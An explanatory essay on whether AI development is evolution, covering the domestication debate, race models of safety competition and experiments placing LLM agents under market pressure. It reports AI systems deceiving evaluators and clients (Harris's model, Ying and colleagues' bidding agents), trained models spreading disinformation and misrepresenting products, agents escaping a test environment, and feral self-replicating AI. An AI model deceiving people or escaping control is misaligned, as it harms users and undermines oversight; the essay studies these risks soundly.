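To separate the two, they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places evolving populations on several scales instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. One scale measures how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and another measures how accurately traits are copied. Bacteria and mammals are close to the paradigm case on most scales. Empires and most AI companies are marginal cases because they grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce.

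The table gives the main differences that Boudry and Friederich see between AI development and paradigm cases of evolution.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Perhaps copying errors, but also deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies and openly released models |
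| Direction | Nobody foresees or chooses the result | Engineers predict the effects of changes and decide which systems to release |

They consider direction most important. Even if variation were random, a breeder who kept only tame animals would get tamer ones. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems meet this criterion. People have bred many dogs for obedience and killed those that attacked humans, so aggression lowered a dog's fitness. Developers can likewise retrain or withdraw a model that deceives its users.

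AI systems could be domesticated and still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". They point out that people have bred fighting dogs, and that an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Muir's hens show that the traits selection produces also depend on what breeders measure. Commercial breeders did not want aggressive hens, but produced them anyway by testing each hen alone. A developer could make the same mistake by testing its agents one at a time and then releasing them to work alongside thousands of others.

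A capable AI might also work out what its developer is selecting for and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already have selfish aims in order to hide them, so the scenario doesn't explain where those aims came from. If selection were the explanation, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition necessarily erodes safety. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, and regulators and courts punish lapses. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI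 has more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand less of how it works. In their view, this makes AI harder to regulate but does not make its selection blind.

The aviation case shows that competition does not always favour danger, but airline passengers have a strong reason to care about crashes. By contrast, the victims of an AI-assisted fraud may never have chosen the AI that the fraudster used.

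Boudry and Friederich accept part of the argument they criticise. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, they would have "gone feral", and selection might well favour those that resisted control.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI may soon approach this state. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they distinguish two kinds of scenario. In breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment without anyone imposing it. According to a release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control. They also warn that AI could evolve quickly,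 because it can pass on acquired improvements and doesn't have to wait for useful mutations.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses two of Müller and colleagues' examples. Tierra is a digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see the system as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry classes it as breeding because the agents' chances of leaving offspring depend on coding tests that people chose.

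They also disagree about how far animal breeding resembles AI development. Müller and colleagues object that farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which have little effect on whether they can control a cow, while developers select for intelligence, which may reduce their control. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control than earlier programs were. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet.

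Another objection is that selection continues after a developer releases a model. A platform might favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals might favour versions that evade filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but argues that the harm comes from people pursuing profit, as when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes, and that the selection is not blind.

He published a condensed version of these arguments in *PNAS* in July 2026, as *Domesticated, not feral*, and the three authors wrote a short reply. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, describes the reply and answers it on four points:

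- **Precaution.** The authors argued that experts' shared concern about catastrophe justifies the precautionary principle. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the cost of doing without a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify an exception.
- **Deception.** The authors said that deception already emerges from training and could give AIs leverage over people. Boudry sees only an imitation of deceptive people, because a deployed model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.
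- **Inspection.** The authors pointed out that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, since they cannot understand the internal workings. Boudry agrees, but notes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years.
- **The comparison with COVID-19.** The original paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which AI lacks. The authors replied that their point was about regulation, because scientists already knew the routes by which such diseases emerge. Boudry doubts that anyone knew them all.

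Boudry's answer on deception is the least convincing of the four. If a misleading answer earns a model better ratings, the developer has a reason to keep that model and build its successor from it. Deception would then affect future copying even if the model had no goals. Boudry is more convincing when he says that developers retrain models they catch deceiving people, but retraining works only against deception they can detect.

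Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They also agree that imperfect attempts to eradicate such agents would favour the ones hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than human extinction.

A reader's comment under Boudry's later post cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To become feral, the agents would have had to take control of their own reproduction as well as escape.

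### Whether fitness must rise over time

Talk of evolution can suggest that each generation will be fitter than the last, which is true if every model keeps a fixed growth factor and has no altered successors. In the example of developers A and B, the average growth factor would rise from 1.2 in the first period to 1.27 in the second, because the faster-growing models would account for more of the use. The increase equals the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem.

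The theorem fails when successors differ substantially from their predecessors, as they might if AIs designed them. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case as an endlessly branching tree of programs. Program n has fitness fₙ, the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. It designs program m with probability Qₘₙ, which people don't control. If yₙ(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

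yₘ(t+1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

These assumptions don't ensure that fitness rises. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness falls in every generation and can approach zero. Selection can't prevent this, because there is no better line to select.

Long-run success depends on the average growth of a program's whole line of descent, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose one program triples in amount but designs successors that hold steady, while another holds steady but designs successors that double every generation. If each starts at 1 unit, after three generations the first line has grown to 3 units and the second to 4, and the gap keeps widening.

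Fitness converges on the highest reachable value under two further assumptions. One is that fitness has an upper limit. The other, called η-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed probability η of designing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. The population then keeps copies of its best designs, and these eventually outgrow the rest. Without the upper limit, programs of low or zero fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

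High fitness in this model means only that people give a program's descendants plenty of computing power. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two independently inherited parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Under the same two assumptions, selection drives both parts to their maximum. If capability can add at most 10 and deception at most 3, average fitness approaches 13.

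This partly answers the objection that deception presupposes selfishness. The programs need no aims of their own, as long as some of them mislead evaluators and the evaluators reward them for it. Harris suggests relying on automated tests instead of human judgment, although AIs might still exploit the tests. His model omits people's responses to what the AIs do, so developers in it never learn to detect deception. It also omits communication between AIs and the merging of different systems, although borrowing between companies was one of the main differences on the Darwinian scales.

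### Several breeders

The model also has a single fitness function, as if one breeder allocated all the computing power, but real developers choose separately and compete with one another. Müller and colleagues argue that when many people can copy and modify openly released models, the result is closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry calls it a "decentralized multi-breeder scenario" and says most crops and dogs developed this way. Thousands of breeders with different tastes produced different breeds, so he thinks having many selectors makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish.

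The comparison with dog breeding leaves out the effect of competition on the breeders. Someone who kept an unfashionable kind of dog could usually go on keeping it, but an AI developer whose models sell badly may lose the money and computing power it needs to build more. Competition can therefore change which developers' standards prevail.

Suppose developer C selects its models to score 0.8 for safety, developer D selects for 0.4, and neither changes its standard. They start with equal use, but C's use grows by 10% a year and D's by 50%. After five years, C has only 17% of all use, and average safety, weighted by use, has fallen from 0.6 to 0.47. Neither developer chose that average, though each got the models it wanted. In the Price equation, the whole decline comes from selection between developers.

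Boudry and Friederich describe Darwin's category of "unconscious selection", which he placed between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In unconscious selection, people favour particular animals and change the breed without meaning to. Similarly, customers who choose between C and D deliberately choose a product, but they do not choose the industry's average safety. Boudry is right that AI development is not blind if "blind" means that nobody selects, but it can be blind if the word means that nobody selects the overall result.

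An economist could describe the same five years as C losing market share, without mentioning evolution. The evolutionary description adds no further cause, but it separates two processes that people often group together as competitive pressure. Suppose instead that C and D both start at 0.6, grow equally fast, and each cut their standard to 0.5 for fear of the other. Average safety falls by 0.1, and the whole decline is transmission change, because the developers never differed and so there was no selection between them. Hendrycks would call both cases natural selection, but they need different remedies. Helping C grow would raise average safety in the first case but do nothing in the second, where the developers would need a reason to trust each other's restraint.

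Competition among developers is therefore selection to the extent that they keep different standards and grow at different rates. This doesn't show that it favours selfish or unsafe AI. If C and D swapped growth rates, average safety would rise to 0.73 over the same five years. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that careful developers grow more slowly, which Lewontin's conditions don't imply.

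## Game models of developers who pay for safety

Careful developers will grow more slowly than careless ones if precautions slow them more than accidents slow their rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can show when this happens and when it leaves everyone worse off. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an online introduction to one game theory model, gives a simple case. Each of two developers can triple its own payoff by taking a risk, but each risk has an even chance of leaving both with nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and the other 0.5. If both do, each can expect 0.75. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both take the risk even though each would do better if both played safe.

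### The short race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who race in pairs to dominate some field of AI. A safe developer takes W rounds to finish and pays a cost c in each for precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and works s times as fast, finishing in W/s rounds. In every round the two split a market income b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they share if they tie. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. In each round its conduct is also exposed with probability f, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

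Fitness here is a developer's average payoff per round. Developers tend to copy the policies of others that earn more, so selection is among policies. If the units of selection were companies instead, copying a rival's policy would count as transmission change.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the market income, so b and c hardly matter, which leaves four payoffs.

| Developer's policy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
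|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/2W |

The unsafe payoffs contain s because an unsafe developer collects the prize in fewer rounds. Developers are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when B/2W > (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/s

To find which policy selection favours, Han and colleagues ask whether one safe developer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than one unsafe developer is to take over a safe one. In a large population, this comes down to which policy earns more when half of all rivals are safe and half are unsafe. Adding up each row of the table gives B/2W > 3(1 − p)sB/2W, or

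p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Both conditions match the paper's. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize from safe rivals and half of it from unsafe ones. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off if all developers are safe once p exceeds 0.33, but selection favours safety only once p exceeds 0.78. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, simulated 100 developers, giving unsafe ones this same speed advantage. Over the long run, unsafe developers made up 81% of the population when p was 0.75 and almost none when p was 0.9.

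The remedy depends on where in this range p lies. If p is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 here, a developer earns more by being unsafe even against a safe rival. Safety is then strongly altruistic, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, would make it worthwhile. If p is above 0.67, a developer that expects its rival to be safe earns more by being safe too, so credible assurances of safety could be enough.

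The conflict would also shrink if developers more often raced others with the same safety policy, just as altruists in biology do better when they interact mostly with each other. Suppose that a fraction r of races pair developers with the same policy and the rest pair them at random. Selection then favours safety when p > 1 − (1 + r)/((3 − r)s). With s at 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.60 when r is 0.5 and to 0.33 when r is 1, where the conflict disappears. Frontier developers have little chance to sort themselves this way because they compete for many of the same customers.

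The threshold for selection rises with the number of developers in each race. With N developers, it is 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. For five developers it is 0.94, while the threshold for everyone to be better off safe stays at 0.33. The selection threshold rises because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to beat all the safe ones.

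Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm when p is below 1 − 1/s, where developers earn more if all are unsafe. This conclusion depends on measuring payoff per round, which makes a prize won in two thirds of the time worth 1.5 times as much. If only the total payoff counted, universal safety would be better at any p above zero, and selection would favour safety only when p is above 0.67, whatever the value of s.

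### Long races and reciprocity

In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and developers depend mainly on their income from each round. Han and colleagues also include conditionally safe developers, which act safely in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. This reciprocity fails in a short race because an unsafe rival is still certain to finish first. In a race of a million rounds, a conditional developer is at a disadvantage against an unsafe rival for only the first round, and two conditional developers stay safe throughout.

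Suppose that b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and nobody exposes unsafe conduct. If p exceeds 0.50, developers earn more when all are safe than when all take risks. Selection favours unconditional safety over unsafe development only if p exceeds 0.64, but it favours conditional safety if p exceeds 0.25. Conditional safety therefore removes the conflict when p is between 0.50 and 0.64. It also creates the opposite conflict when p is between 0.25 and 0.50, where safety spreads although developers would earn more if all took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policies that encourage risk-taking may be needed in long races.

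Part of that result comes from the payoff formula. It makes the risk of disaster proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer is unsafe, yet it assigns no risk to a conditional developer that retaliates for almost the whole race. If that developer bore the same risk as its rival, selection would favour conditional safety above 0.50, exactly where safety is better for all developers.

The opposite conflict still arises under strong monitoring. If f is 0.5, selection favours unconditional safety at any p, because a safe developer takes over the sales of a rival that gets caught. But when p is below 0.33, developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. These comparisons include only developers' earnings, so they can't show that the public would benefit from more risk.

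### What rivals know about one another

Reciprocity also requires developers to see what their rivals are doing. Conditional developers in this model always know their rival's last move, even when f is zero and no regulator or customer ever finds out.

More information can instead increase the danger when developers have no chance to respond. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a random capability between 0 and μ and let it choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which is 0 if they don't mind a rival's success and 1 if they consider it as bad as a disaster. They then find the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

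Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses just enough safety to stay ahead, which is its lead divided by e. Extra teams tend to shrink that lead. More teams mean more danger except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only the weakest teams skimp on safety, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

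Transparency has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because firms can respond to what they see. Two firms choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

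Suppose two firms' capabilities start level with safety, which advances at a fraction g of full speed. Both firms gain more from keeping pace with safety than from racing if the effective hazard of racing exceeds (1 − g) times the rate at which profits grow when both race. If that growth is 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the hazard must exceed 5% a year. A firm may still race above this threshold, because it also gains by getting ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome at low hazard. At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high hazard, pacing remains stable but racing doesn't. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin*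 (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that decide when to stop. At high risk, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

### When cheaper safety doesn't help

So far safety has meant going slower. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy safety and performance separately, using computing power for both. If a developer spends Xₛ on safety and Xₚ on performance, it gets

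performance = G·Xₚ^β

safety = A·Xₛ^α/performance^θ

Safety here is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and G are constants, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of spending increases safety or performance. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of total performance, and a disaster caused by any developer harms them all.

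Suppose that cheaper computing power lowers the price of safety research, and each developer doubles both kinds of spending. This multiplies each developer's safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, safety rises by 19% when θ is 0.5 but falls by 16% when θ is 1.5. If two developers each had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, that fall would lower their joint chance from 81% to 78%.

Developers need not double both kinds of spending, but Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition applies when identical developers choose how much to spend. Cheaper computing power makes the outcome less safe whenever θ exceeds α/β. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of values and don't claim a proof.

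In the solutions given in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, where θ is zero, a discovery that makes only safety cheaper raises safety, although developers also spend more on performance. Safety doesn't change if the discovery makes only performance cheaper, because a developer that moved the savings into safety would share the benefit with its rival and fall behind in the contest.

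Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a slightly more careful developer can increase the risk, because its competitor cuts precautions to keep up. In the earlier example of developers C and D, by contrast, helping the safer company grow raised average safety because neither company changed its standards. In the model, if the more careful developer also expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the less careful one is often better.

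A subsidy large enough to leave one developer without serious rivals can bring the risk close to zero, because that developer can then concentrate on safety. This result assumes a prize of fixed size. If better performance were valuable in itself, even a developer without serious rivals would have a reason to keep improving performance.

### Audits, liability and trust

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common speed limit could achieve. In his model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while their spending on safety stays fixed. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common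 rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

Gan took the figures for racing from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in his model so that companies would choose that pace. The model therefore can't show that companies are racing this hard, but it can be used to compare remedies if they are.

He separates two reasons for racing. Each company wants to win the prize, and each counts only its own share of the hazard it creates, which is an externality. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize before the externality closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. When that chance is 25%, it closes 69%. These shares depend on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for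 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second.

By these averages, making companies count the whole hazard, as an ideal liability rule might, would by itself close more than 60% of the gap in the first case and about 80% in the second. Actual liability would close less of the gap, since a company can't pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it.

Audits are much less effective in this model unless they limit speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan finds that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. Even if every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Restraint by one company is also much less effective than a common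 rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Users might reward careful developers without any agreement between companies. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated interactions between users and AI companies, and defines trust as checking a system less often. Easy monitoring is important because it lets users judge how much trust a company deserves. Without the right incentives, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

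### Testing the assumptions

The loser of the short race gets nothing, which overstates the conflict if several companies can prosper together. If the runner-up received a quarter of the prize, the threshold at which selection favours safety would fall from 0.78 to 0.60 with s at 1.5. If it received half, the conflict would disappear. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that advanced AI may support several coexisting solutions, which would weaken the conflict by leaving the runner-up a share of the prize.

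In the short race, a company that is naturally more than s times as fast as its rival can take every precaution and still win. The company behind has more reason to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which human players' position in the race affected their choices. Han and colleagues' players have only three fixed policies, so they can't become more careless when they are losing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds unequal connections between developers to a race of this kind and finds that what is best for the group still depends on how long the race lasts.

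Han and colleagues also report that the thresholds in a short race stay the same if a disaster harms the safe rival as well. But this is weak evidence that harm to the safe rival doesn't matter. In their model, a safe developer never gets the prize against an unsafe one, even if the unsafe one fails, so it has almost nothing to lose in a disaster.

If disasters instead strike independently and a surviving developer takes the prize when its rival fails, developers are better off all being safe when p² > 1 − 1/s, and selection favours safety when 1 + 2p > s(1 − p)(3 + p). With s at 1.5, the thresholds for p are 0.58 and 0.59, so the conflict almost disappears. It was large in the original model because a careless developer's failure also deprived its careful rival of the prize.

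Harm to people outside the race has the opposite effect. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that many of the worst risks may fall first on an AI's developers and immediate users, which would give developers a reason to be careful. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If each failure in the original short race caused outsiders a loss equal to the failed developer's half of the prize, universal safety would be better for society once p exceeded (1 − 1/s)/2, or 0.17. Selection would still favour safety only above 0.78, because the outsiders' losses would not affect developers' payoffs.

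## Experiments that put AI agents under market selection

The size of a careless competitor's gain is an assumption in the game models. Experiments can measure it by having large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compete in simulated markets and games. In most of these experiments, the competitors are single agents, not companies. Some involve no selection, because the agents change through retraining or by rewriting their own instructions.

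### A market that charges for words

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) paid 20 agents to answer arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per round for submitting any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. Its replacement received a rewritten copy of the system prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. Prompts therefore varied, affected profits and passed to successors, which satisfies Lewontin's three conditions.

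Each of the three conditions had ten runs of 25 rounds. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The neutral condition had no money, and two randomly chosen agents left each round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end |
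|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. A model does better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Prompts that discouraged writing out steps, such as "You are a silent calculator", made agents cheaper to run but worse at arithmetic. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The loss of accuracy was a side effect of selection, like aggression in commercial hens. The agents could not have planned this, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them the payment rule and gave them no feedback or memory.

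At the start, the average agent lost 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. By the last round, the average agent was earning 70 units in the accuracy market but still losing 60 in the token market, so selection for shorter answers had probably not finished.

The neutral condition helps separate selection from copying bias, which is part of transmission change in the Price equation. A model that rewrites a prompt may tend to make it more careful, whether or not careful agents earn more. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117). If the rise was real, copying pushed accuracy up, and selection in the token market was strong enough to reverse that effect.

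Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition, as did token use in the token market. Token use in the accuracy market did not differ significantly (p = 0.212), so copying alone might explain why those agents wrote more. The comparison is also imperfect because the neutral condition replaced two agents a round, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average. Any bias therefore had more chances to accumulate in the neutral condition.

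The experiment covers one model, one kind of problem and one instruction for rewriting prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use are correlated, so the collapse illustrates a mechanism but does not show how common it is. They wrote the payment rule themselves, so the market counts as a kind of breeding in the debate over AI evolution, but it produced a trait that was not part of the rule. The conflict is between an agent's survival and its customers' interests. The market has no companies that could lose customers when their agents answer badly, so the experiment can't show whether competition between companies would correct the problem.

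### Training on an audience's choices

Only the mix of agents changed in Pilgrim's market, not the agents themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead retrained individual models to please an audience. Two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people each chose the one they preferred. Another language model played these people, using assigned personalities.

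In one method, El and Zou trained the model to imitate whichever message the majority chose. In another, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Model and task | Contests won against untrained version | Harm | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
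|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

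The harms could be subtle. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the source article gave at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

The large percentage increases come from small counts. Qwen's disinformation rose 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and its misrepresentation rose 40%, from about 9 sales pitches to 13. El and Zou averaged three rounds of checking, but that doesn't show how much the counts would vary if they retrained the models. In their abstract, they also pair some gains and harms that come from different models or methods. For example, they list a 4.9% gain in votes, which Llama achieved with text feedback, beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen trained by imitation alone.

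Of the 20 harm rates El and Zou measured with this audience, 18 rose, all except Llama's rates of social media disinformation under the two training methods. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details, 7 of the 20 rates fell. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose in every case with both audiences, so those two findings are the most reliable. Training also made Llama more persuasive to real people, who preferred the trained version's sales pitch to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

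All of the change here was transmission change rather than selection among firms, because the two messages competing for the audience's approval came from the same model and no seller gained or lost market share.

A simple calculation shows how retraining and shifts in sales might combine. Suppose two sellers have equal sales and both use the untrained Llama, so 2.28% of their pitches misrepresent the product. One seller retrains its model, which raises its own rate to 2.60% and the average across both sellers to 2.44%. If that seller then takes 55.9% of sales, the average weighted by sales rises only to 2.46%. Retraining therefore adds about eight times as much misrepresentation as the shift in sales. If the other seller retrains too, each returns to half the market, so neither has gained sales, but customers are worse off because 2.60% of all pitches now misrepresent the product.

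A developer can refuse to let its models be trained for a particular task. When El and Zou tried to train a closed OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because OpenAI blocks training on election content. They found no comparable block for sales or social media.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents revise themselves after competing for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders try to win over a client who can't see their true costs and abilities. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both terms. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that compares the bidders' claims with the facts. After one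 session, an agent reflects on the result and rewrites its own instructions.

When GPT-5's instructions said nothing about deception, its win rate rose from 6% to 48% after it rewrote them, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Both figures rose for all six models. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. But each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and there was no population in which an alternative could spread. Deception was also common before any rewriting, when even models without permission to deceive made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

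The win rates before the rewrite are hard to trust. In those sessions, each bidder made a single proposal and the client had to choose one of the two, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the longer sessions. But here they never exceed 16%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The paper's two measures of deception are also inconsistent. If each session has only one turn, the share of sessions with a false claim must equal the share of turns with one, but Qwen's figures are 88% and 52%.

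Ying and colleagues also advised some agents to be honest or to deceive, a test that doesn't rely on the comparison with those early win rates. Gemini won every contest after being advised to be honest, although about 40% of its turns still contained false claims. In nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies developed under advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time with one developed under advice to be honest. This suggests deceptive strategies transfer more easily to new clients, at least when the clients can't check claims or remember who misled them. As with El and Zou's sellers, the conflict is between a competitor and its customers, and the change comes from revision rather than selection.

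### Cooperation across generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an earlier study, did include selection and tracked generosity towards other agents. In it, 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gave up. Everyone does better if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources. No pair meets twice, so an agent can't repay a favour directly, but donors can see how the recipient treated its last partner and how that partner had behaved before.

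Vallinder and Hughes had AI agents play a game in which an agent's fitness was the resources it held after 12 rounds. The richer half survived, and six new agents joined them, writing their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The game then started again. Each run lasted ten generations and used a single model, with five runs for each of three models. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it showed some increases followed by collapses.

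Selection within the group sometimes favoured the more generous agents. It did so in six generations of the most successful Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. Claude's strategies had become more elaborate and gave less to agents that had been stingy, so generosity could be an advantage. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition, so they couldn't tell how much of the trend came from selection and how much from this copying bias.

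Allowing agents to punish one another had mixed effects. An agent could give up some of its resources to destroy twice that amount of another agent's. Claude agents did this in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average than when punishment was unavailable, while Gemini agents did it in 14% and ended up poorer.

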